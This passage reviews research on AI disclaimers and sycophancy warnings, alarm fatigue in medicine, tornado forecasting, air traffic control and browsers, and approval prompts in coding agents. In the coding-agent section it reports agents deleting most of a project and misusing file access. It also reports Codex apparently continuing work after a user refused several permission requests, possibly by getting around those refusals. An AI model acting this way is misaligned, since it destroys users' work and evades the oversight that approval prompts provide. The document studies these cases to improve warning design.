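*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this standard line with fuller warnings. Of the 500 American participants, 116 saw only the line at the bottom of a chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of using AI and giving an example of a bad answer. Some read about general risks and some about risks specific to health, and about half also read how language models work. Everyone then viewed the same five conversations about health.

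Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 among people who saw only the standard line and 2.73 among those who read the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health lowered trust more than cards about general risks. The study had no group without any notice, so it measured what the cards added to the standard line's effect but not the effect of the line itself.

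Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to rely on AI. Confidence instead fell from 3.97 to 3.85, which could be due to chance. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

Despite this result, the cards may still have improved decisions, because confidence isn't the same as good judgement. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about AI trusted it most and were most confident about when to rely on it. For them, lower confidence might be an improvement. The cards brought these people's trust closer to that of better-informed participants, while confidence rose only among people who already knew more about AI. However, participants rated their trust minutes after reading several examples of bad answers, and the study didn't test whether the effect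 lasted.

The cards made people less inclined to prefer AI over a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition such as arthritis. They had no clear effect on its use for emotional companionship, where people preferred AI whatever they had read.

### Labels on an assistant that always agrees

A notice could in principle help more when the fault it describes is constant, because users could then correct for it every time. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, which studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree with users. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

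One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first said that the chatbot was AI, and the second said that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The third repeated the second's warning and added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. Participants then rated the chatbot and said how far they thought they were in the right and whether they should apologise or otherwise repair the conflict.

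| Difference from no label, in standard deviations | "AI, not human" | Warning about sycophancy | Warning about sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's moral qualities | no clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
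| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The figures in the last two rows could all be due to chance. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the sycophancy warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how it influenced them. People felt just as understood and validated with the warnings as without them, and the researchers suggest that the chatbot's influence may work through those feelings.

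The contrast between people's opinion of the chatbot and its influence on them is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The sycophancy warnings changed people's belief that they were in the right by almost as much as their view of the chatbot's objectivity, though only the latter change was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and their margins of error for the effect on people's belief that they were in the right extend to about 0.20, so the experiment can't rule out a small but useful effect. It does rule out a large one, which is discouraging for a label that was accurate and stayed on screen throughout the conversation.

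### Laws that require notices

Lawmakers have also required fixed notices. California's Senate Bill 243, which became law in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default repeat this at least every three hours. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the bill alongside New York's proposed S9051B, which aims to keep features considered unsafe for minors out of AI companions.

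The notice that California requires resembles the "AI, not human" banner, which had no detectable effect in the experiment. The experiment isn't a fair test of the law, because the notice is for people who might mistake a chatbot for a person, and the participants had probably realised that they were talking to an AI. But it does suggest that such a notice won't make people more resistant to a chatbot's advice.

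A law can also set a goal without requiring a specific notice. Kim and colleagues describe Article 14 of the draft EU AI Act as requiring ways to prevent over-reliance. They advise regulators to wait for more research before setting blanket rules on how AI systems express uncertainty, because small changes in wording may change the effect.

### The best case for disclaimers

The most favourable evidence for a fixed disclaimer comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which tested three interventions on 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Good and bad advice were about equally common by design. For one group, all the advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another group saw highlights on words with high model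 uncertainty, and a third got the reasoning without the final answer.

These results for the logic questions count only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The last row is the ratio of the two rates, where 1 means no discernment.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlights | No final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
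| Switched to wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

The disclaimer, the highlights and the missing answers all reduced over-reliance in at least some comparisons, but the highlights and missing answers also seemed to make people less likely to follow good advice. Only the disclaimer clearly improved the ratio. People who saw it also gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice, which didn't happen in the other groups.

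The evidence is thin, however. The improvement in the ratio was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it was one of many comparisons, with no correction for multiple testing. Final accuracy on the logic questions didn't clearly differ between groups. On the bean jars, no intervention clearly improved the ratio, although the disclaimer made people move less towards the advice overall.

The difference between the two tasks suggests that disclaimers may be most useful for answers that users can check but otherwise wouldn't. A logic question contains everything needed to check the answer, so someone who takes the disclaimer seriously can work through the argument again. People can't count beans hidden behind other beans, so a reminder to verify an estimate can only make them trust it less. This explanation also fits Kim's finding that random hedges helped people who could search the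 web.

Disclaimers should also help new users most. Jones and colleagues found that trust in AI advisers tends to start high, and a disclaimer may be the first information new users get about an assistant's error rate. Disclaimers are easy to show, and they reach people who would never look up that rate. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* suggests that they may work best for new users and in short interactions, such as with a tutoring chatbot that students use occasionally. It cites a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance.

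The paper also predicts that the effect will wear off as people learn to ignore a message that never changes. Its participants saw the disclaimer only four times, while a regular user of an assistant may see a disclaimer thousands of times a year.

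## What happens to warnings in everyday use

Most people in laboratory experiments see a warning for about an hour, while a doctor, an air traffic controller or a programmer may see the same one for years. People at work also have training and colleagues, and they face consequences for mistakes. Field studies record how people respond to warnings under these conditions, but can seldom show why, because several causes tend to occur together. A doctor may dismiss a drug alert because alerts of that kind are usually wrong, because it is the fortieth of the day, or because acting on it would mean phoning a pharmacist and rewriting the prescription.

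The first two causes, a low PPV and a large number of warnings, are linked because false warnings contribute to both. The assistant in the earlier example, which is wrong 5% of the time, gives 135 warnings per 1,000 answers, and 30% of them are true. If its developer halves the false-warning rate, the number of warnings drops to about 88 and the PPV rises to 46%. If users then heed more of the warnings, either change could be the reason. The two causes are therefore easiest to tell apart in settings where warnings are rare but mostly false, or frequent but mostly true.

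Frequent warnings can also lose their effect through habituation, in which people respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated. Habituation can happen even when every warning has been right, whereas the cry-wolf effect depends on experience of false warnings.

### Drug alerts and reminders in medicine

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses. A research review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings.

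An override rate alone doesn't measure how carefully doctors read alerts. A doctor may override a drug-interaction alert because the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble. If nine in ten alerts call for no change, a doctor who reads every alert carefully will override 90% of them, and so will one who obeys a tenth of them at random. To tell these doctors apart, someone has to review the patients' records and see which of the overridden alerts mattered.

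*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians to look for the causes of overrides. Acceptance of clinical reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder in a visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The study found no evidence that workload itself affected acceptance, or that clinicians became less responsive to a new alert over the following months.

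This suggests that the number of reminders in one visit mattered more than clinicians gradually tuning out any single alert. But the result doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of reminders from the effect of their value. A reminder that a clinician has already seen and declined for the same patient contains little new information, so clinicians had good reason to give it less attention.

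### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are a better test of low PPV because they are rare and mostly false. Roughly three in four American warnings are false alarms, a share forecasters call the false alarm ratio. This ratio equals 1 minus the PPV and is not the same as the false-warning rate. Tornado warnings therefore have a PPV of about 25%, the level at which people in the alarm experiment by Getty and colleagues became clearly slower to respond.

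*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the strongest evidence of harm. It used differences in the false alarm ratio across the United States to explain deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, with other factors held constant. False alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms if that meant detecting fewer tornadoes.

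The study measures casualties, which are the outcome that matters most, and doesn't rely on people to remember or report their own behaviour. But it has no data on whether anyone took shelter, and places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons the regression didn't control for.

In a later study, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of each event. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, which agrees with the casualty data. But a county's actual ratio did not predict what people there believed it to be. False alarms may change behaviour without changing stated beliefs, as they seemed to in some laboratory studies, or the counties may have differed in some other way.

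*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the share of tornado warnings in a county that were false nor the number of warnings there predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. The average respondent lived in a county where about 87% of tornado warnings over the previous five years had been false, but estimated the figure at 39%. The correlation between the actual and perceived ratios was about 0.01.

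Lim's null result is fairly informative, because the published p-values suggest that a rise of one standard deviation in the actual ratio is unlikely to have lowered the odds of protective action by more than about 9%. That is hard to reconcile with a rise in deaths of 12% to 29%, if deaths rose because people failed to shelter. Two things weaken the comparison. Counties had only about 13 warnings each in the five years, so their ratios were noisy, and noise can hide real effects. Almost every county also had a high ratio (for about 30% of respondents, every warning had been false), so the surveys can't show how people would behave if most warnings were true.

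Lim found that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to report having acted, which looks like the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. People who thought alerts were accurate were also more likely to say they had acted. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms, think better of the forecasts and take shelter more often.

People may also forgive false tornado alarms more readily than other false alarms. Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% agreed that a false alarm made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% agreed that it made them second-guess future warnings. These answers reflect intentions, and people may overestimate how prudently they would act.

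The sheer number of warnings can hardly explain any of this, because 13 warnings in five years is fewer than three a year. If false tornado alarms do cost lives, low PPV is the likelier reason. The cost of responding left little trace either. People in mobile homes are supposed to go elsewhere for shelter, which takes more effort than going to a basement, yet they were as likely as others to report acting. (Lim's question counted collecting supplies as action, so it could have missed a reluctance to leave home.)

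Researchers still disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings, known as the cry-wolf effect. Trainor and colleagues note that most research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such effect, and that the contrary findings were recent. Any effect on the public's response to tornado warnings is probably smaller than the alarm experiments suggest, but even a small one could matter because tornadoes can be deadly.

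### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers are trained professionals who see alerts far more often than the public does. Their radar system gives a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close, and a low-altitude warning when an aircraft may come too close to the ground or an obstacle.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities. False alerts made up 47% of the total. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond to them more slowly, and aircraft did not come too close more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

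This result conflicts less with the laboratory findings than it seems to. The alerts were true 53% of the time, well above the level at which responses slowed in Getty's experiment. Controllers can also check an alert by looking at the radar, and in the chemical plant experiments the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared once people had a quick way to check. A comparison of five facilities could also miss a moderate effect.

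The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had commissioned a broader study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (2007), Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai examined 607 conflict alerts, 178 low-altitude warnings and recordings of what the controllers said. Each facility handled either aircraft cruising between airports ("en route") or aircraft near airports ("terminal"). The first row of the table gives the published figures. The other two rows are based on the assumption that controllers acted before the alert equally often in both settings.

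| | Conflict alerts, en route | Conflict alerts, terminal | Low-altitude warnings, en route | Low-altitude warnings, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 62% | 44% | 91% | 61% |
| Response before the alert | 25% | 38% | 6% | 27% |
| Response after the alert | 13% | 18% | 3% | 12% |

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts and 87% to 97% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances, meaning that they were correct by the system's rules but weren't useful to controllers. Adding the first two rows of the table gives almost the same numbers, so they seem to have counted an alert as a nuisance if the controller didn't respond or had already responded. An estimate made this way can't be used to detect a cry-wolf effect, because an alert that a controller wrongly ignored would also count as a nuisance.

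None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, which is the better evidence that controllers were right to ignore them. But there were only a few hundred, and a sample that small could easily contain no errors even if one ignored alert in 500 led to one.

The two American studies differ on how many alerts were unhelpful, partly because an alert can be true but useless. A controller who has already told a pilot to turn away from another aircraft gains nothing from an alert about the two. PPV counts every true warning as a success, even if the person already knew about the problem. A caveat from an AI assistant can be redundant in the same way, for example when it tells a pharmacist that two drugs interact.

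A laboratory researcher might also mistake a slow response to a warning for distrust. *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025), a working paper for IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports median delays from a 2008 FAA analysis. Controllers who acted took about 88 seconds to give the pilot an instruction after a conflict alert and about 38 seconds after a low-altitude warning. After conflict alerts, they seem to have been waiting to see whether the conflict would resolve itself.

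A newer study, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* by Diack, Blundell and Li, examined 315 conflict alerts from West African airspace between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers judged 313 of them false, which gives a PPV of 0.6%. In 229 cases the system had mistaken two position signals from one aircraft for two aircraft, and in another 29 there was no aircraft at all.

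These alerts were rare and almost always false, with fewer than one a day across the whole airspace, so the case comes close to isolating the effect of low PPV. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% said they analysed such an alert before acknowledging it, and 27% said they suppressed it. Most therefore reported checking, much like the students in the chemical plant experiment who had the option to check when the PPV was 0.1. The controllers may have overstated how often they checked. Checking also took effort, since 73% said that false alerts increased their workload.

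A facility can respond to false alarms by turning a warning off for everyone, which studies of individual controllers miss. IFATCA describes an approach control unit that switched off its conflict alert because technicians could not adjust it to the unit's separation rules. A South American air traffic service used the same telephone ring for every kind of safety alert and silenced it because it would have rung all day. Some services turn off alerts for a single aircraft, such as one dropping parachutists, but at one service this removes every type of alert for that aircraft. Records of how controllers respond to alerts come only from places where the alerts are still on, so they may understate the harm that false alarms do.

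### Browser warnings and habituation

Web browsers warn users about sites that may contain malware or steal passwords. They also warn when they can't verify a site's identity, usually because of a problem with its security certificate. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt measured how often people clicked through to the site anyway, using data on more than 25 million such warnings in Firefox and Chrome.

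| | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and phishing warnings | about 10% | about 25% |
| Certificate warnings | about 33% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed most malware warnings, even though they were free to ignore them and nobody was watching. People clicked through certificate warnings more often, which was somewhat reasonable. These warnings often appear because a site's owner has let a certificate expire or set it up wrongly, so only a small share of them indicate an attack.

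Chrome's users ignored certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox's. Low PPV can't explain the difference, because both browsers warned about much the same faults. Firefox required more clicks to continue. It also remembered exceptions by default, so its users saw no second warning when they returned to a site, while Chrome's users might see one at each visit. Repeat visits therefore added to Chrome's total but not to Firefox's, which may explain part of the gap. The extra clicks probably mattered too, which means that the inconvenience of ignoring a warning affects behaviour, as well as the inconvenience of obeying it.

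Click-through rates can't show whether people read a warning before dismissing it. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used brain scans instead, and found that activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply when people saw the same security warning a second time. Participants were only looking at images, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the drop. Repetition alone seems to reduce the attention people give a warning, although a weaker response in the brain doesn't necessarily lead to a worse decision.

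### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex often ask for permission before they run a command, change a file or go online. These prompts combine most of the problems in the older settings. They are frequent and look alike, most of the actions they ask about are harmless, and work stops until the user answers.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite a report that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts. Like an override rate in medicine, this figure says little by itself, because approving 93% of prompts is correct if 93% of the actions are fine. To find out how people decide, Salerno's team interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. These are the answers of the 107 who went on to the questions about permissions:

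| How people say they handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Check more carefully when the request is unexpected | 63.6% |

A third of respondents had noticed themselves becoming less careful. Salerno and colleagues point out that the true share may be higher, because people don't always notice a habit or admit to it. But most also said they looked harder at risky or surprising requests. If that is accurate, habituation is selective, and people save effort mainly on requests that resemble earlier harmless ones. They could then miss a harmful request that looks routine.

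The interviewees gave several reasons for approving permission requests without much thought. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar, and also said there were too many to go through. Another complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a fast tool. A third often approved requests in a rush to deliver work. Salerno's team concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a tool that treats past approvals as the user's settled preference could be badly wrong.

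A simple calculation shows how these causes differ. Suppose that a share p of prompts are for harmful actions, that a check takes time c and exposes a harmful action with probability q, and that a harmful action would cost the user time L. Checking a prompt is worthwhile when

L > c ÷ (p × q)

If one prompt in 100 is for a harmful action, and a check takes 20 seconds and always exposes it, checking is worthwhile when the action would set the user back more than about 33 minutes. Losing a day's uncommitted work would set them back much further. A lower PPV (a smaller p) or a slower check (a larger c) raises the threshold, and either may make it sensible to approve without looking.

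The number of prompts doesn't appear in the formula. Someone who gets 200 prompts a day has as much reason to check each one as someone who gets two, as long as each check still takes 20 seconds and works equally well. But 200 checks take over an hour, and people may lose focus long before the last one. A large number of prompts therefore does harm mainly by making people tired or short of time, which can lead them to stop checking even when every check is still worthwhile.

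### Prompts that hide what a command does

The formula also shows why a prompt has to be informative. If a check exposes only a third of harmful actions, the threshold in the example rises from 33 minutes to 100.

Many prompts make checking hard because they show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, analyses 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Some describe weaknesses or demonstrated attacks, not actual harm. An uninformative prompt was one of the causes in 31 of the 290 reports. Even a careful user would probably approve a request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The same user would probably approve an ordinary command to build a project, which could set off a malicious component that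 reads the user's private login key without any sign of this in the prompt.

Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports. In some of them, the user had turned on what programmers call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), in which the agent acts without asking. Zhong and colleagues say that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. People can also turn off a protection for one task and forget what else it was protecting. A user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

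These counts can't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because people post about disasters and not about uneventful sessions, and nobody knows how many sessions ran with or without it. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, fewer than mistakes by the model (168) or weaknesses in the software that runs the agent and enforces its limits (218).

Having a person approve each action doesn't guarantee protection either. Salerno's team cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task went ahead because a participant had explicitly approved them.

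### Careful reviewers who approve without looking

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether careless approval simply reflects a careless programmer. In a survey, 203 developers reported how carefully they reviewed an agent's code and how often they approved its actions without close review. The survey listed seven types of action, such as reading secret files, running destructive commands and using the internet.

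Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance. A developer can study finished code at leisure and compare it with the previous version, while a command appears in the middle of other work and may leave no trace in the code. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

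Developers who knew of problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear of and how freely they approve actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The more probable explanation is that people who delegate a lot differ from others in ways that the survey didn't measure, since hearing about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless. One of Salerno's interviewees said that "horror stories" about agents had led to more caution.

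In the survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy approved more actions without close review and were no more likely to use protections such as restricted access, so they did not appear to compensate for the added freedom with other safeguards. However, the answers are self-reported, and developers may have interpreted "without close review" differently, from a quick, competent glance to no glance at all.

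### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Usage data suggest a less worrying interpretation. Wu's team cites data from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often. If experience only made people complacent, they should have interrupted less. They may instead have switched from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

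The surveys partly support this. In Salerno's survey, which allowed more than one answer, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 50.5% said they set limits on it before it starts. However, 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. Paying little attention to prompts is also more reasonable when something else limits the damage an agent can do. Several interviewees paid less attention to prompts when the agent was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what it can reach.

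The usage data have other possible explanations. Experienced users may give agents longer and harder tasks, which give them more chances to interrupt. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using the agent, leaving experienced users who were always more comfortable with automatic approval. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time and compare similar tasks to determine which explanations are right.

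Users also tend to interrupt agents for different problems from those that approval prompts are meant to catch. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user who is watching can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but deleting a folder or sending out a password takes a fraction of a second, too little time for the user to react. In the reports that Zhong's team collected, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm immediately, yet full recovery was impossible in 40% of the cases with a known outcome.

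An agent is also harder to monitor when the user doesn't know why it isn't asking for permission. One of Salerno's interviewees was fixing a bug with Codex and refused several of its requests. After a while Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found a permitted way to do the job or a way around the refusals.

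## Designing warnings that keep reliance matched to reliability

Users tend to stop reading permission requests when they get hundreds in a session, but they can't stop a harmful command if they get none. A developer therefore has to decide how likely an error must be before the assistant warns about it. Developers can also change what a warning says, how easily users can check it and when they see it.

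### Choosing a threshold

Suppose first that users respond to every warning. A false warning then costs them a needless check (f), and a missed warning costs them the harm that a check would have prevented, minus the cost of the check (m). The assistant should warn about an answer when the chance p that it is wrong is high enough:

p > f ÷ (f + m)

People can use the same rule to decide whether to respond to an alarm. If a check takes one minute and an error wastes 20 minutes, f is 1 and m is 19, so the assistant should warn whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. An assistant that follows this rule will give fewer warnings as it becomes more accurate, because the rule depends on the chance of an error.

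The rule works less well if false warnings lead users to ignore true ones. In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and its developer can choose between two warning thresholds with the same d′.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a warning (out of 50) | 45 | 30 |
| Right answers with a warning (out of 950) | 285 | 57 |
| d′ | 1.8 | 1.8 |
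| PPV | 14% | 34% |
| Errors caught if users check every warning | 45 (330 checks) | 30 (87 checks) |
| Errors caught if users match probabilities | 6 (45 checks) | 10 (30 checks) |

Users who check every warning catch 15 more errors with the loose threshold than with the strict one, but they make 243 more checks. The extra checks are worthwhile if a missed error is more than about 16 times as bad as a check. Users who match probabilities check 14% of the warnings with the loose threshold and 34% with the strict one, so they catch more errors and spend less time checking with the strict threshold.

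Most people probably fall between these extremes. Users catch more errors with the loose threshold as long as the share of warnings they check is more than two-thirds of what it would be with the strict one. For example, if they checked 60% of the loose threshold's warnings and 80% of the strict one's, they would catch 27 errors with the loose threshold and 24 with the strict one. Relying on unflagged answers is also riskier under the strict threshold, where 2.2% of them are wrong, compared with 0.7% under the loose one.

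Weather forecasters face the same choice. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, changed the standard model of a forecast's value so that the share of people who heed warnings depends on the false-alarm rate. A simple version shows why this matters. Let B(t) be the benefit of warnings at threshold t if everyone responds, and r(t) the share who actually respond. The real benefit is then roughly

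V(t) = r(t) × B(t)

B is highest when the threshold is f ÷ (f + m), and raising the threshold slightly from there barely reduces B. If fewer false warnings would make people respond more often, this small increase raises V, so the best threshold is higher than f ÷ (f + m).

### Evidence for a stricter threshold

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this idea with 60 students in the simulated chemical plant. Three in ten containers were faulty, and students couldn't check whether an alarm was true. One group had a loose alarm with a PPV of 43%, and another had a strict alarm with a PPV of 69%. Both alarms had a d′ of about 1.7.

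Students who used the strict alarm missed fewer faulty containers than students who used the loose one, even though the strict alarm itself failed to flag more of them. They missed fewer because they followed the alarm exactly, while most students with the loose alarm responded to only some of its warnings.

The student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's study, by contrast, did better with a looser alarm, but most of its alerts were still true, unlike those of the loose alarm in the chemical plant. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time could give mostly false warnings even with a strict threshold, as in the illustration. These alarm experiments can't show how users would respond to such an assistant.

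Developers also have reasons to prefer loose thresholds, largely unrelated to how users behave. Zirk and colleagues doubt that many developers will build a system that is prone to misses if they could be held responsible for events it failed to flag. A developer can defend an ignored warning more easily than a missing one, even if the user suffers the same harm.

A developer who starts with a loose threshold may not be able to undo its effects quickly by tightening it later. Schuler describes a 2022 experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people identified underwater vessels with an automated aid. People's use of the aid rose only slowly when it started out unreliable and improved, and fell by a larger amount when it started out reliable and got worse. If users respond to warnings the same way, starting with fewer, more credible ones would be safer.

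### Graded warnings

A developer can use several thresholds instead of one to create a graded alarm, whose levels show how likely a fault is. Researchers call this a likelihood alarm. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three systems in the same chemical plant, with 44 students. Each system gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. One gave a single kind of alert, and the others divided their alerts into two or three levels.

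The table's last column adds the strict alarm that Zirk's team tested later. The final two rows are estimates that assume students couldn't tell true alerts from false ones at the same level.

| | One level (loose) | Two levels | Three levels | One level (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV at each level | 43% | 88%, 29% | 88%, 50%, 18% | 69% |
| Alerts answered | 38 of 68 | 16 of 16, 12 of 52 | 16 of 16, 12 of 18, 1 of 34 | about 34 of 34 |
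| Faulty containers repaired (out of 30) | 16 | 18 | 20 | 23 |
| Good containers repaired needlessly | 22 | 10 | 9 | 11 |

Wiczorek's team tested three systems, with one, two and three alert levels. Students answered every top-level alert and ignored most of the weakest ones. They made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three. They clearly made fewer needless repairs, but the number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly between the systems.

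With three levels, students ignored nearly all the weakest alerts. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students may have turned the graded system into a simple alarm with a stricter threshold. Zirk's results support this, because 10 of the 14 students with the same three levels mostly ignored the weakest one. The graded alarm still prevented misses less effectively than the strict one, but Zirk's team considers the graded alarm a good compromise for developers unwilling to remove the weaker alerts.

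Graded alarms can also save time when people can check them. In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, students answered about 70% of the alerts from a one-level system. With two levels, they answered 99% of the strong alerts and 31% of the weak ones. Students who could check the alerts made better decisions with both systems, but did worse at their other task only with the one-level system.

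Other evidence is less favourable. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from adding another alert level for their student pilots, though the levels reflected the distance between aircraft more than the likelihood of a conflict. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) asked students to look for weapons in images of luggage with an automated aid. When the aid was right 90% of the time, students detected weapons worse with graded advice than with plain "Danger" or "Safe" messages. Their sensitivity (d′) with graded advice was 1.87, below the 2.56 the aid would have achieved alone.

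One possible reason is that words such as "possible safe" led people to doubt advice that was usually right. At reliabilities of 70% and 80%, the two kinds of advice did not clearly differ. Each reliability level had only six students, so a few unusual people could have strongly affected the results.

In AI assistants, the closest equivalent to the chemical plant's multi-level alarms is the confidence label. People in Fregosi's experiment followed these labels even when they were a poor guide to accuracy. The plant's alarm levels were accurate, unlike the hedging phrases that Liu and Cohan studied. Adding more levels would help little until a model can better rank its own answers by how likely they are to be correct.

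### Telling users how often warnings are right

Users who knew how reliable a warning was could in principle decide how to respond, but they are unlikely to work out its reliability alone. In the tornado surveys, for example, people's estimates of the false alarm ratio were almost unrelated to the real one.

Schuler reviews several attempts to tell people these numbers. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2009), participants used an imperfect aid that identified soldiers as friends or possible enemies, and those who knew its PPV relied on it more appropriately than those who did not. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) gave participants in a flight simulation information about an aid's hit rate, but their performance did not improve.

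The two tasks differed, so the type of number may not explain the results. But users can't work out a PPV from a hit rate alone, and the calculation is hard even for experts who have all the numbers. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians to estimate the chance that a patient with a positive test result had a disease. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients.

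An assistant with the strict threshold in the illustration could therefore tell users that about 34 in 100 answers with a warning are wrong, compared with about 2 in 100 without one. The second number matters because users rely on it being low whenever they skip checking an answer that has no warning.

These numbers would hold only for users whose questions are about as hard as those the developer tested. If a user asked harder questions and 20% of the answers were wrong, then with the same hit rate and false-warning rate, 71 in 100 flagged answers and nearly 10 in 100 unflagged ones would be wrong. Such a user would be safer with no number than with one that understated the error rate of unflagged answers by a factor of five. The developer could reduce the problem by giving separate figures for different kinds of question.

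Statements about an aid's reliability may also matter less once people have experience with it. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) gave people true or false statements about the reliability of an aid that was right 75% of the time, then had them use it for two or four days. According to Schuler's review, the statements did not affect how often people followed the aid. In Schuler's own experiment, people who knew how often alarms were true adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who did not.

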